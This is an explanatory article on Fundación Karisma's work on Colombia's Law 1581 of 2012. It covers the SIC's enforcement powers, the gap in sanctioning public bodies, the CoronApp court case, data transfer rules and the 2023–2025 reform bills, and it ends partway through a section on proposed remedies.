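# Fundación Karisma and Colombia's personal data protection law: enforcement, reform and automated decisions

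## Colombia's data protection law, its regulator and Fundación Karisma

Fundación Karisma is a Colombian civil society organisation that works on human rights in digital settings. Part of its work concerns what personal data the state and companies collect, how they use it, and what people can do when a record is wrong or should not have been kept. The main law in this area is Law 1581 of 2012, Colombia's general data protection law. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), the government agency for competition and consumer protection, applies it. Karisma has criticised how the authorities enforce the law, taken positions on bills to change it, and used data protection arguments against the Sisbén, the database and algorithm that sort Colombian households by poverty and vulnerability for access to social programmes.

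### Fundación Karisma

Karisma turned twenty in 2023. Fundación Karisma (2024) describes how its work spread from access to knowledge and open science to privacy and freedom of expression. Its annual report for 2022 set out four lines of action: democratisation of knowledge and culture, autonomy and dignity, civic participation, and social inclusion. Digital identity and the exploitation of data, including the Sisbén, come under autonomy and dignity. Catalina Moreno Arocha and Juan Diego Castañeda took over as co-directors in February 2024. *Informe de gestión 2024* (Castañeda, Moreno Arocha and Rodríguez, 2025) puts that year's income at about 2.96 billion pesos (some 727,000 US dollars), two thirds of it from project and cooperation funds. Google and Meta, which hold a great deal of personal data, also contributed, and the two categories of private money that include them made up 6 per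 cent of the total.

The organisation usually starts with research and then takes its findings to Congress, the executive or the courts. Its staff followed 54 bills that mentioned technology in the 2023–2024 session of Congress. They also speak at public hearings and submit written comments. In 2022 they commented on a draft cybersecurity decree and on a ministry resolution about personal data in state systems, and they intervened before the Constitutional Court in a challenge to an article of the code on security and coexistence. Much of the technical evidence comes from K+LAB, Karisma's digital security and privacy laboratory. It dates from 2017 and was the first in Colombia designed by and for civil society, according to Artists at Risk Connection's *Featured Organization*. Its staff examine websites, applications and election software from the outside. The makers of such systems are not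 always open about them, so independent testing adds to what researchers can learn from contracts, public records and replies to information requests, according to Fundación Karisma's *k lab*. Karisma says in its staff profiles that one of the laboratory's experts, Stéphane Labarthe, previously worked as an engineer, auditor and digital security officer at the French data protection agency.

### The constitutional right and the two laws

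Article 15 of Colombia's Constitution gives everyone the right to know, update and correct the information gathered about them in databases and files. Colombians call this right habeas data. Congress has developed it in two main laws. Law 1266 of 2008 covers financial data, such as the records that banks and credit bureaus keep on who has paid their debts. Law 1581 covers personal data in general.

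Law 1581 is a statutory law (*ley estatutaria*) because it regulates a fundamental right. Congress therefore had to pass it by a special procedure, and the Constitutional Court reviewed it before it took effect. The Court ruled in 2011 (C-748), and the president signed the law on 17 October 2012. According to Semana's *La privacidad entra en la era de la IA con una regulación* (2026), the law was still the core of Colombian data protection in August 2026, and the prospects for reform were uncertain.

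Article 2 of Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2012), the general data protection law, exempts databases regulated by Law 1266, purely personal or household files, journalistic archives, intelligence databases, databases for national security or against money laundering, and the census. The principles of Law 1581 still apply to these databases within certain limits. The law applies in full to all other databases of personal data, whether a public body or a private business runs them.

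Colombia's data protection law defines personal data as any information that can be linked to an identified or identifiable person. Processing (*tratamiento*) means any operation on that data, including collecting, storing, using, circulating or deleting it. The controller (*responsable del tratamiento*) is the person or body that makes decisions about the database or the processing. A processor (*encargado*) handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as a firm that hosts a hospital's records.

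### The regulator

Article 19 makes the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) the data protection authority, acting through a specialised office, the Delegatura para la Protección de Datos Personales. That office monitors public and private bodies under both laws, according to the SIC's *Data Protection* page. The Superintendence of Finance also has some data protection powers over the financial institutions it supervises, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*. The SIC belongs to the executive branch, and the President chooses its head. President Abelardo de la Espriella named a new one in August 2026, as Pulzo's *De la Espriella nombró a la nueva superintendente de Industria y Comercio* (2026) reported.

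Besides handling complaints, the SIC can use its Article 21 powers to open investigations on its own initiative, demand information from controllers and instruct them on how to comply with the law. It rules on transfers of personal data abroad that the law's standard exceptions don't cover, and it can recommend changes to the rules as technology develops. It also runs the national register of databases, a directory that anyone may consult. Controllers who register must file their data policies there, and those policies then bind them.

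### Principles, authorization and duties

Article 4 lists eight principles. Legality means that processing must follow the law. Purpose means that the controller needs a legitimate aim and must tell the person what it is. Freedom makes consent the normal basis for processing. Truthfulness or quality requires data to be complete, exact, up to date, verifiable and understandable, and prohibits the processing of partial or misleading data. Transparency, defined fairly narrowly, lets people find out at any time whether a controller or processor holds data about them. The article's wording does not extend this principle to how a body uses the data to reach a decision. The last three principles restrict who may see and circulate the data, require technical and organisational security, and oblige everyone involved to keep non-public data confidential, even after their work with the data ends.

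The rule on authorization applies the principle of freedom by requiring a controller to obtain the person's prior, express and informed consent. Under Article 9, the consent must be in a form that someone can check later. When asking for it, the controller must explain what it will do with the data and why, what rights the person has, and how to reach the controller. It must also make clear that questions about sensitive data are optional.

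Article 10 then removes the need for authorization in five situations:

- a public or administrative body requires the information in the exercise of its legal functions, or a court orders it;
- the data are public in nature;
- there is a medical or health emergency;
- a law authorises the processing for historical, statistical or scientific purposes;
- the data concern the civil registry, where the state records births, marriages and deaths.

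The exception for public bodies matters most for Karisma's work, because much of what the state does with personal data can count as the exercise of a legal function. The exception removes only the duty to obtain consent. The article requires anyone who accesses data without prior authorization to comply with the rest of the law, so a public body must still keep the data accurate and secure and respond to the people whose data it holds.

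Sensitive data have stricter rules. Article 5 defines them as data that affect a person's privacy or could lead to discrimination if misused, including data on racial or ethnic origin, political orientation, religious or philosophical convictions, union membership, health and sex life, and biometric data such as fingerprints. Article 6 prohibits processing them, with exceptions. The main exception is when the person has given explicit authorization, which is not required where another law waives it. Others cover a person's vital interests when that person is incapacitated, non-profit groups' internal records about their own members, the defence of rights in court, and historical, statistical or scientific work that takes steps to remove people's identities. As written, Article 7 bans processing the data of children and adolescents unless the data are public in nature.

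Article 17 sets out controllers' duties, most of which put these principles into practice. A controller must keep a copy of each authorization, protect the data against loss and unauthorized access, and correct errors and pass the corrections on to any processor. It must also write an internal manual for handling queries and claims, report security breaches to the SIC, and follow the SIC's instructions.

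### A complaint against a company

Suppose a private gym in Bogotá uses its members' fingerprints to open the turnstile. A woman cancels her membership, learns that the gym still has her fingerprint, and wants it deleted.

She can first ask what data the gym holds on her by sending it a query (*consulta*) under Article 14. The gym has ten working days to answer, and up to five more if it explains the delay. To have her data deleted, she must send the gym a claim (*reclamo*) under Article 15, in which she identifies herself, sets out the facts, gives an address and attaches her documents. If something is missing, the gym has five days to ask for it, and if she does not supply it within two months, the law treats the claim as withdrawn. Once the claim is complete, the gym has two working days to mark her record "reclamo en trámite" (claim in progress), and the mark must stay there until the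 gym decides. It has fifteen working days to decide, or up to 23 if it explains the delay.

The gym refuses. Only now can she go to the SIC, because Article 16 requires her to exhaust the procedure with the controller first.

The SIC can demand information from the gym and investigate. If she shows a definite risk to her fundamental rights, it can block the data temporarily while it decides. If it finds that the gym disregarded her right, it can order the gym to delete the print. In July 2026 it used the same kind of power to order a residential complex to delete facial recognition data, as El País' *La SIC ordena a un conjunto residencial eliminar datos de reconocimiento facial* (2026) reported.

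A sanction is a separate matter from the order to delete. Once the SIC has established a breach, Article 23 offers it four:

- a fine of up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages, on individuals as well as on the institution, which the SIC can repeat for as long as the breach continues;
- suspension of the processing for up to six months, with a list of the corrections that the controller must make;
- temporary closure of the processing operations, if the suspension runs out and the controller has not made those corrections;
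- immediate and permanent closure of an operation that involves sensitive data.

Fingerprints are biometric and therefore sensitive data, so even the last of these sanctions could apply in the gym's case. The SIC sets the level of the sanction by considering the size of the harm or danger, any profit from the breach, repeat offences, obstruction of the investigation, disobedience to its orders, and any admission made before the decision.

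The maximum fine is 2,000 times the monthly minimum wage in force when the SIC imposes it. For 2026, that wage was as much as 2,000,000 pesos including the transport allowance, according to El País' *Tome nota* (2026), which would make the maximum 4 billion pesos. The actual limit would be somewhat lower, because the transport allowance is a supplement to the wage. Baker McKenzie put the maximum at about 600,000 US dollars at 2024 rates.

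Article 23 sets the ceiling in minimum wages, but a 2023 law created another unit for such amounts, the Unidad de Valor Básico (UVB). The finance ministry adjusts the UVB every year for inflation, excluding food and regulated prices (Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público, 2023). If the SIC converts the ceiling into UVB, the amount in pesos follows prices instead of wages, and the calculation above no longer gives the exact limit.

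A company can appeal within the SIC, as World Foundation and Tools for Humanity, the companies behind Worldcoin, did. The two companies had paid people to have their irises scanned. According to Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026), the SIC's investigations directorate ordered them on 3 October 2025 to close their sensitive data operation in Colombia immediately and permanently, and the Delegatura confirmed the order on appeal on 18 June 2026, a decision that cannot be appealed further. The companies also had to delete everything they had collected, as Zapata Quinchía (2026) reported in *SIC dejó en firme el cierre de Worldcoin y Tools for Humanity*.

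According to Baker McKenzie, a controller can face civil claims for damages as well as sanctions from the SIC, and processing data without consent is a criminal offence that carries four to eight years in prison.

### The same complaint against a public body

Now suppose the turnstile is in a sports centre run by the city government. The woman has the same right to have her data corrected or deleted, because Law 1581 covers both public and private databases. The same claim process and deadlines apply, and she must still wait for the answer before going to the SIC.

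The first difference concerns consent. The city may reply that it didn't need her authorization because it required the fingerprint in exercising its legal functions. The SIC would then have to examine whether managing a sports centre requires fingerprints, and how the exception fits with the stricter rule for biometric data. Even if the city wins that point, its other duties still apply.

If the SIC finds against the city, it can still order the deletion, at least on the wording of Article 21, which does not distinguish between public and private controllers. The second difference is that a paragraph at the end of Article 23 limits all four sanctions to private persons and bodies, so the SIC cannot fine the city, suspend its processing or close the operation. When the SIC notices a suspected breach by a public authority, the same paragraph requires it to send the case to the Procuraduría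 General de la Nación, the Inspector General's office, "para que adelante la investigación respectiva" (to carry out the corresponding investigation).

The SIC investigates whether a controller broke the data protection law. When a case reaches the Procuraduría, which disciplines public officials, it investigates whether particular officials failed in their duties. Law 1581 sets no deadline or scale of penalties for the disciplinary investigation and leaves both to the disciplinary rules for public servants.

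## Karisma's criticism of how the law is enforced

Karisma objects most strongly to the way the law treats public bodies, which the SIC cannot sanction and must refer to the Procuraduría. In *Tecnología y derechos humanos*, its 2022 proposals for the new government's four-year development plan, Karisma wrote that Colombia had no data authority that could act when public bodies failed to protect data, so people had no real forum to contest a leak or an unauthorised use. It cited a newspaper column by its then director, Carolina Botero, titled "La Procuraduría tiene huérfana a la protección de datos personales" (the Procuraduría has left personal data protection an orphan).

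As a description of the law, this goes a little too far. The SIC can still issue orders to public bodies, and it writes to them about their practices. In September 2023 the SIC (2023) asked the Departamento Administrativo de la Función Pública, the department in charge of public employment, to anonymise or encrypt the private information that people could consult in its records. It added that complying with the transparency law did not excuse breaking the data protection law, and it appealed to the principle of coordination between public bodies.

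The division of authority between the SIC and the Procuraduría has also caused confusion. In April 2021, more than eight years after Law 1581 came into force, someone asked Función Pública (2021) whether "public authority" in Article 23 meant the same as "public entity", and whether the Procuraduría could discipline private parties that perform public functions.

Enforcement could also be weak because the SIC sanctions companies too rarely or too lightly, or because it is too close to the government to supervise it. Karisma cautiously questioned the SIC's independence in 2017. It does not criticize the number or size of the SIC's fines in its main texts on these subjects, from 2015, 2017 and 2022.

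### The Carpeta Ciudadana

Karisma's concern about the state's own databases goes back at least to the Carpeta Ciudadana (citizen folder) project. The 2014–2018 national development plan allowed the government to offer everyone an official email account and an online folder for public and private documents, possibly including medical records. Public bodies could also use the folder to send official notices. Karisma commented on the project in late 2015. Its text is undated but mentions a meeting on 27 November and emails from early December of that year.

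Redpatodos, a collective to which Karisma belongs, had already questioned the ICT ministry in 2014. The ministry replied that compliance with the law and a good information security model would be enough to deal with the risks. Karisma disagreed, arguing that security keeps data from leaking, but people also need protection from officials who misuse their access, and that a system that brings everyone's documents together makes misuse easier. Anyone able to cross-reference the data could profile the people who receive subsidies, or find out which illnesses people have and where most abortions take place.

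The government had presented citizens as the owners of the data in their folders. Karisma thought this was misleading, because the state already holds people's identity records, medical histories and property tax payments. A person could at most decide which public bodies received a document through the folder, and any body left out would get the information some other way. Karisma also gave little weight to consent here, since people have little real choice when a powerful institution tells them to do something.

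Karisma proposed a much smaller system that would show people which documents the state holds, let them authorise one public body to share a document with another, and record each exchange. It said the government should map the flows of data and assess the risks to privacy before choosing any model. This is part of "privacy by design", which means building privacy protection into a system from the start, and Colombian law did not require it. At the November meeting, Karisma learned that the ministry's consultants were comparing models on cost, sustainability and information security, and were treating privacy risks mostly as "sociocultural" matters. By then, the design had cost more than 4 billion pesos.

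Karisma did not think a legal duty would be enough by itself. It cited Ian Brown's study of smart energy meters in Britain, where European law required privacy by design and the government had adopted its language, but without the commitment needed to make it work.

Most of this criticism is about the ministry and the content of the law, and little is about the SIC. It matters for enforcement because the complaint procedure in Law 1581 starts once a person has a grievance, but Karisma wanted someone to examine the system before the state built it. Karisma acknowledged some progress, as the planners had begun to consider which authority should supervise data protection in the public sector.

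### Biometric data and the national identity system

In its 2022 proposals, Fundación Karisma applied similar reasoning to the Registraduría Nacional del Estado Civil, the body that registers and identifies Colombians. The Registraduría was building a biometric database with facial records of the whole population. Karisma objected that no adequate rules limited the database's use. The Registraduría could offer identification services to other public bodies and to companies, using data that people cannot refuse to provide.

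Karisma asked for clear rules on what the public and private sectors may each do with the data. It also asked for the Registraduría's current agreements to be published so that citizens could monitor them. It marked the proposal as urgent, but accepted that the national government would need the help of oversight bodies to impose all of it.

The facial database also makes mass surveillance possible. Medellín, Bucaramanga and Bogotá were contracting surveillance systems with facial recognition, and Karisma wanted Colombia to adopt the moratorium the United Nations had proposed in 2021. It argued that nobody had shown that the technology reduces crime, and that its use stigmatises the poorest parts of a city. Karisma said the government should assess how any such system would affect human rights, and stop the project if it found a potential violation.

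Venezuelan migrants were in an even weaker position, because they had to provide facial images, iris scans, fingerprints and other data to enter and settle in Colombia. Karisma wanted them to be able to refuse without losing their rights, or at least to understand what they were agreeing to and follow what happened to their data. It did not mark this proposal as urgent, because the state had already collected the data and the main task was to limit its use.

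These demands go beyond better enforcement of Law 1581. Explicit authorization, the law's main safeguard for biometric data, offers little protection to someone who needs an identity document. The principle of purpose still applies, but without seeing the Registraduría's agreements, outsiders can hardly check whether it complies.

### CoronApp in the courts

The best documented data protection court case in which Karisma took part concerned CoronApp, the national government's COVID-19 application. Palacios, Crovo and colleagues (2022) recount in *Tecnologías digitales para la pandemia* that the government first promoted it as a source of information, then added symptom reports, digital contact tracing and mobility passports. Their report, a joint project of Karisma and the Universidad del Rosario, examines the web forms and the one mobile application that five departmental governments used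 in the pandemic. They stress that a health emergency does not release public authorities from the principles of purpose, legality and transparency. Most of the five tools were still running more than a year after their launch.

In CoronApp's first weeks, Karisma's laboratory found a serious flaw in the application, which sent all its data, including personal data, without encryption, so anyone observing the connection could read it. Fundación Karisma reported the flaw on 7 April 2020 and published it ten days later, and the correction followed on 22 April. Fundación Karisma (2021) also criticised the privacy policy, which set no criteria for sharing users' data with third parties and no limits on which public or private bodies could receive it.

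Later that year airports began requiring passengers to use the application. On 27 November 2020 four women filed a *tutela*, a fast court action to protect fundamental rights, against the health ministry, the national health institute, the civil aviation authority and three airport operators. One of them, Juanita Goebertus, was a member of Congress. Another, the journalist Claudia Julieta Duque, whose communications the state had illegally intercepted, refused to install the application. The women sued in their own names, so the case was not formally Karisma's, but Fundación Karisma (2021) published the claim on its website. In it, Goebertus described handing over her flight details and health information against her will, without being offered an alternative. In the appeal, which Fundación Karisma (2021) also published, the women argued that the ministry's rules did not oblige passengers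 to use the application.

The replies in Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-143 de 2022* (2022) show how hard it can be to establish who is responsible for data in a public programme. The ministry said the health institute was responsible. The aviation authority blamed the airport operators' staff, and the operators replied that they were following the ministry's resolution. The health institute accepted that it was the controller but insisted that the application was voluntary. It said it could not delete the women's data itself because another state agency processed the data on its behalf, and that it had asked that agency to delete them. One airport operator argued that the women should have used the supervision and sanctions procedure in Law 1581, but the regulator in charge of that procedure has no power to fine the health institute.

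A Bogotá court rejected the claim in December 2020 because it saw no evidence of misuse of the data. The appeal tribunal agreed in February 2021, and added that the women had not asked the processing agency to delete their data. One judge dissented because he thought the majority had failed to analyse the scope of Law 1581, and that the ministry's own rules allowed less intrusive ways of following up passengers.

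Karisma joined at the next stage, when it and other Colombian and Latin American organisations asked the Constitutional Court, which selects the *tutelas* it reviews, to take this one. They said that the Court had no case law on habeas data when the state uses digital technology for public health in an emergency, and they wanted it to clarify the Article 10 exception for health emergencies.

The Court took the case, but the ministry had dropped the application from its airport rules in June 2021. In April 2022, seventeen months after the women filed their claim, the Corte Constitucional (2022) held that the dispute over the airport requirement had become moot. It found their request for deletion inadmissible because they had not first asked for it outside court. A temporary measure can therefore collect a great deal of data and end before the highest court rules on it.

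### Data transfers and the SIC's independence

Karisma's most detailed comments on the SIC's own work are about transfers of personal data to other countries. With some exceptions, Law 1581 allows these transfers only to countries that offer an "adequate" level of protection. A country is adequate if it meets minimum standards set by the sending country, and those standards cannot be lower than the guarantees in Colombian law.

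In early 2017 the SIC published a draft circular to put this into practice. It set out the standards and listed 40 countries that the SIC considered adequate. For any other country, the controller had to check whether it met the standards and, if it did not, ask the SIC for a declaration of conformity before transferring the data. For *transmission* (sending data to a processor), the controller could either obtain the person's authorization or rely on a contract.

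In its *Comentarios al proyecto de circular externa* (2017), sent to the SIC on 8 March, Fundación Karisma welcomed the draft. It agreed that the United States did not have an adequate legal level of protection, particularly for foreigners. It cited the 2015 judgment in a case brought by Max Schrems, in which the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the decision that had allowed data transfers to the country.

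Karisma's first objection was that the SIC had not explained its choices. The draft did not mention that Colombia was then seeking recognition from the European Union as a country with adequate data protection. It also did not discuss the consequences for internet services, even though most Colombian traffic went to the United States. Europe had negotiated a new arrangement with the United States after the Schrems judgment to keep data moving, and Karisma wanted the SIC to explain how Colombia would deal with the same problem.

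The SIC had published its list of adequate countries before settling the standards, and it did not explain how it had assessed them or why it had left others out. Karisma asked for a simple way for anyone to challenge a country's place on the list, since a similar right had made the Schrems case possible. It also wanted a full procedure for declarations of conformity, with deadlines and officials responsible for meeting them. Spain allowed its authority three months for the equivalent decision. Karisma warned that the SIC would need more resources to do this work.

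Other, more technical comments were that the draft concentrated on stored data and neglected the security of data during transfer, and that it mentioned authorization without specifying that this had to be express.

In its comments on the standards, Karisma suggested that a country should count as adequate only if its data protection authority was autonomous and independent. It pointed out that this was already a standard in Europe, but that Colombia could hardly demand it of others when its own authority did not necessarily meet it.

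The SIC's legal position supports that doubt. The President has the power to choose its head, and the decree on its functions, published by Función Pública, tasks it with advising the government and helping to formulate data protection policy. It also performs any functions the President delegates to it. The SIC may therefore help shape a government policy and later have to investigate how a ministry carries it out. Karisma's comments, however, gave no example of the government influencing a data protection decision, so the criticism concerns the SIC's structure rather than its conduct in a particular case.

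The SIC adopted the final rules in August 2017 as Circular Externa 005 and listed the United States among the countries with adequate data protection. This listing avoided the disruption to internet services that Karisma had warned about but contradicted Karisma's assessment of American law.

### The record of sanctions

The SIC has used its strongest powers against private bodies in at least some cases. The Worldcoin closure and the order to the residential complex both concerned biometric data, the subject of some of Karisma's most urgent demands, but neither involved a public body.

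Two academic studies look at the sanctions more systematically. Arango Castrillón, in *Las obligaciones y sanciones por incumplimiento de la Ley 1581 de 2012*, reviews the most relevant sanctions on companies between 2019 and 2024, comparing the type of breach with the final decision. A selection of important cases can show what the SIC punishes, but not how often. Murillo Muñoz and Riascos Sarria (2024), in *Análisis cuantitativo y cualitativo de las Resoluciones*, analyse the resolutions in which the SIC sanctioned controllers or processors during 2022. This avoids choosing only prominent cases, but still leaves out complaints that ended without a sanction. Judging whether the SIC punishes too rarely would require comparing its sanctions with all the complaints it received and the breaches it found.

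The SIC has also audited its own data protection work. The audit, *Gestión Integral de Datos Personales* (2025), includes recommendations and an improvement plan.

Studies of sanctions can provide even less evidence about Karisma's main criticism, because public bodies cannot appear in their samples, however they treat personal data. The relevant evidence would be how many cases the SIC has sent to the Procuraduría, how long the Procuraduría took to handle them, and how many led to discipline for an official or a change in how the public body handled data.

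## Karisma's position on the reform bills

In November 2023 Karisma asked Congress to withdraw a bill that would have rewritten Colombian data protection law, although it agreed that the law urgently needed updating. Carrascal Rojas, Sánchez Arango and colleagues had filed the bill, *Régimen General de Protección de Datos Personales* (2023), that August as Bill 156. Karisma made its request in *Comentarios de organizaciones de la sociedad civil* (Fundación Karisma, 2023), a letter to the ten representatives in charge of the bill. El Veinte, which defends freedom of expression in the Colombian courts, and Access Now, an international digital rights group, also signed the letter.

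### The November 2023 letter

The three organisations wanted a reform that would bring Colombia into line with inter-American human rights standards, pull together its scattered data protection rules and incorporate the Constitutional Court's rulings. They thought Bill 156 did not reflect what courts and regulators had done in the previous decade. Its explanatory statement covered some of this work but left out an important part.

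The organisations proposed starting again from "phase zero". Before any drafting, academics, companies, civil society and the supervisory authorities would discuss what approach the new law should take and which rules to update, add or repeal. The organisations recommended following Argentina and Brazil, which had consulted widely on their own data protection bills, and argued that a bill prepared this way would meet less resistance in Congress. They also wanted public hearings to help decide the bill's subjects and structure. Under the existing process, people had "escasos cinco minutos" (a bare five minutes) to comment on a text that others had already written.

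They also argued that the bill put data protection disproportionately above other fundamental rights, especially freedom of expression and access to information, and that several of its articles directly contradicted inter-American standards.

The last part of the argument concerned the Constitutional Court, which reviews a statutory law automatically, but only once, and afterwards treats the matter as settled. A mistake that survives the review is therefore hard to challenge, and Congress can correct it only by passing another statutory law.

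Law 1581 already has a problem of this kind in Article 7, which bans the processing of children's data. *Informe de Ponencia para Segundo Debate* (Gaceta del Congreso, 2025), a report by the representatives in charge of a later bill, notes that the Court found the ban disproportionate in 2011 but upheld the article on condition that the authorities read it less strictly. The article's wording has differed from its binding interpretation ever since.

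The letter is much stronger on procedure than on content. The organisations proposed no alternative wording and no timetable for the consultation. They also did not discuss the drawback of waiting, which was considerable by Karisma's own account of the law, because the SIC would remain unable to sanction public bodies until a reform passed.

### Press freedom as an example

The organisations did not name the articles they thought endangered other rights. Article 2 of the bill can serve as an example, though they did not choose it.

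Carrascal Rojas and colleagues kept Law 1581's exemption for journalistic files and other editorial content, but only if the processing did not violate people's data protection rights or other fundamental rights. Someone who wants a news story removed will usually claim such a violation, so the exemption could fail when journalists most need it.

The Fundación para la Libertad de Prensa (FLIP), a Colombian press freedom organisation, made this objection at a public hearing on 7 March 2024, transcribed in Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública Número 28 de 2024* (2024). FLIP's Luisa Fernanda Isaza described a doctor who had pressed journalists to remove their reports about false qualifications in plastic surgery. A few months after publication, the doctor argued that the reports were no longer relevant. A court later convicted the doctor. Isaza feared the bill would give people in that position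 a better legal tool, and asked for an unconditional exemption.

El Veinte's director, Emmanuel Vargas, who had signed the November letter, now asked Congress to remove Articles 25 to 29 and Article 78. He said they restricted expression unnecessarily because Colombians could already demand a correction, sue for damages, bring a criminal complaint for defamation or file a *tutela*. He also worried that the SIC, which belongs to the executive, would rule on complaints against the media. These arguments from El Veinte and FLIP fit the general concern that Karisma had signed on to, but Karisma did not go through the articles in this way.

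### Karisma at the March 2024 hearing

Juan Diego Castañeda, by then one of Karisma's co-directors, spoke at the same hearing. He accepted that people needed stronger guarantees, but said that everyone first had to know what they wanted to change. He said they lacked a place and a method for working out which parts of the law had succeeded, which had failed and which needed updating.

Castañeda compared the task with Colombia's move to an accusatorial criminal justice system, which had taken a lot of preparation, and said that other countries had spent years on their data protection bills. He suggested consulting people about the data that affected them, such as health, employment and sexual data, or the data of indigenous communities. A longer process would also give companies and public bodies time to prepare. He said the questions still to settle included sanctions and compensation, the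 authority's reach and capacity, and the use of earlier decisions by the Court and the SIC.

The SIC's delegate for data protection had called data the oil of the twenty-first century. Castañeda agreed, but said the comparison should include the damage done by extraction as well as the value of the product.

Each speaker had four minutes and could ask for one more, so the maximum was the same five minutes that the organisations had complained about four months earlier. María Fernanda Carrascal, one of the bill's authors, told the hearing that it had 108 articles. The chair, Duvalier Sánchez, stopped two participants from reading prepared texts because the rules of Congress forbid it.

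More than 22 people spoke in two hours and twenty minutes. Sánchez, a co-author of the bill who also coordinated the committee's work on it, also asked for written observations and said they were especially useful because they could be more precise. A few extra minutes for each speaker would not have met the organisations' main demand, which was to take part before there was a text. The resolution that called the hearing quoted the Constitutional Court's view that such sessions exist to let citizens state their positions on bills before Congress, not to deliberate or decide.

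Carrascal said that the authors had spent months preparing the bill with experts and public institutions. Sánchez accepted the call to widen the conversation and told Castañeda that they had given everyone who approached them a chance to talk. Neither statement contradicts Karisma's complaint, because meetings with people who know whom to approach are different from an open process with published questions and a known method.

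The hearing gave Castañeda's argument some support, because the participants disagreed about whether the country needed a new law. Stella Vanegas, of the data and privacy association Adapri, thought reform was essential. Lorenzo Villegas, a technology lawyer, thought Law 1581 could still work well for a good while. Vargas had signed a letter that called an update urgent, but described the existing law as fairly complete and said its main defect was the lack of an independent authority, especially for state bodies.

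### The one-year limit

Article 153 of the Constitution requires Congress to approve a statutory law by an absolute majority and within a single legislative year, which runs from 20 July to 20 June. The bill needs four debates in that time, one in committee and one in plenary session in the first chamber, then the same in the second. A statutory bill not finished by then has to start again, whereas an ordinary bill that has passed its first debate can continue in the next legislative year. The Constitutional Court's review comes after the vote and does not count towards the limit.

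At the March 2024 hearing, Sánchez still hoped to win the committee's vote on Bill 156, with fifteen weeks left for all four debates. The bill did not pass. Its supporters filed the proposal again in the 2024–2025 legislative year as Bill 152. That bill also failed to pass, as the sponsors of a third version acknowledged in Gaceta del Congreso's *Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria Número 214 de 2025 Cámara* (2025).

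The limit strengthens the case for consulting early, because Congress cannot spend several years discussing a statutory bill. A discussion as long as Castañeda wanted has to take place before anyone files the bill. The repeated failures also prolonged the debate. The sponsors of Bill 214 said they had used the hearing and thematic meetings to revise their text, with contributions from the SIC, academics and civil society. The new version exempted journalistic activity without the condition that had worried FLIP, although data protection principles would still apply to journalism within limits. This was a real change, but it came from comments on an existing draft, and Karisma had asked for a new start.

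### The 2025 bills and the seven forums

Two bills reached the House of Representatives in 2025. Sánchez, Carrascal and other members of Congress sponsored Bill 214. The government introduced Bill 274, which the SIC had prepared, through the commerce and science ministries. The House joined the two bills and held a hearing on 25 September.

At the hearing, Juan Upegui, the SIC's new delegate for data protection, traced the government's bill to a 2022 forum at the Universidad Externado on the first ten years of Law 1581, according to the transcript in Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública Número 8 de 2025* (2026). The forum concluded that the law needed modernising. In 2024 the head of the SIC told the data protection office to write a bill. The office organised seven thematic forums at public and private universities, attended by experts, academics and industry, and by December it had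 a draft of 35 articles, which Upegui then shortened.

This partly meets what Karisma and its allies had demanded. The forums took place while the SIC was still working out the bill's contents, so participants could in principle influence them. But Upegui did not mention civil society organisations among those who attended, though some of the experts may have come from them. The SIC had already decided to write a bill before the forums began, and it kept control of the text afterwards. Upegui gave no example of a proposal that the office had adopted or rejected because of a forum. Upegui, the bill's drafter, describes consultation by a regulator, while the process proposed in the 2023 letter was more open, with the different sectors settling the agenda together.

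Speakers at the 2025 hearing had five minutes and could receive two more. Upegui got a further minute because his institution had written the bill. Speakers had more time than in 2024, but the bill had again been written before the hearing.

The chair named Carolina Botero, Karisma's former director, among those invited to represent the organisation. The invitation does not show whether anyone from Karisma spoke or what the organisation thought of the two bills. Its criticism of Bill 156 does not necessarily apply to them, because both amended Law 1581 instead of setting out a whole new regime.

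### Foreign companies and new rights

Law 1581 is ambiguous about whether it covers companies that collect Colombians' data from abroad. The SIC holds that the law covers them when they process data in Colombia, but some companies have contested this in court, according to the November 2025 report in the Gaceta del Congreso. The government's bill would have settled the question by covering processing that takes place wholly or partly in Colombia, or that concerns people who live there, wherever the company is. Foreign companies that process data on a large scale would also have had to appoint a representative with full powers to deal with the SIC.

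Bill 214 was more precise about which connections with Colombia would bring data processing under the law. The law would apply if the processing took place in the country, if a company offered goods or services to residents, even free of charge, or if it monitored the behaviour of people in Colombia. A foreign social network with no office in Bogotá would clearly fall under it.

Business representatives had opposed similar rules in Bill 156. Villegas argued that Colombian laws apply only within Colombia, except where treaties provide otherwise, and that the duty to appoint a representative would burden companies all over the world. The government anticipated this kind of objection to its own bill and pointed to the European Union, Brazil and several other Latin American countries, which already apply their laws beyond their borders. A representative would at least give the SIC someone to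 notify, but a fine would be harder to enforce against a company that appointed nobody and had no assets in Colombia.

Both bills added to people's existing rights to know, update and correct their data. People could have data deleted in more clearly defined circumstances, oppose a particular use, restrict processing during a dispute, and receive their data in a format another service could use. They could also object to certain automated decisions.

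The right to oppose a use of data could matter a good deal in dealings with the state, because under Bill 214 it covered data that a public body processes to carry out its functions. The woman whose fingerprint a city sports centre keeps could object on grounds related to her own situation, even if the city had never needed her consent. The city would then have to stop using it unless it proved that it had stronger legitimate reasons. But the right to move data to another service would not apply to this kind of processing.

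The bills differed on when a company could process personal data without consent. Both allowed processing that was necessary for a contract, a legal duty or the protection of someone's life or health. Bill 214 also allowed it for the company's "legitimate interests" if the company first documented why these did not outweigh the person's rights. Public bodies could not rely on this ground. The government's bill was stricter because it did not include legitimate interests. Upegui opposed allowing criteria beyond the law and the person's own will.

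Bill 214 also required privacy by design and a risk assessment before certain kinds of processing, including large-scale use of sensitive data and systematic observation of public places. Karisma had asked for both safeguards in its 2015 comments on the Carpeta Ciudadana, but this does not show that it supported the bill. If an assessment revealed a high risk, the controller had to inform the SIC, but the SIC did not have to respond, which weakened the assessment requirement.

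### Proposed remedies for weak oversight

Neither bill would have let the SIC fine a public body. Bill 214 kept the rule that sends such cases to the Procuraduría, and gave that office eighteen months from the law's entry into force to create or choose a specialised section for them. Upegui also proposed a section of the Procuraduría for data protection, to reduce what he called a protection deficit dating from 2012.

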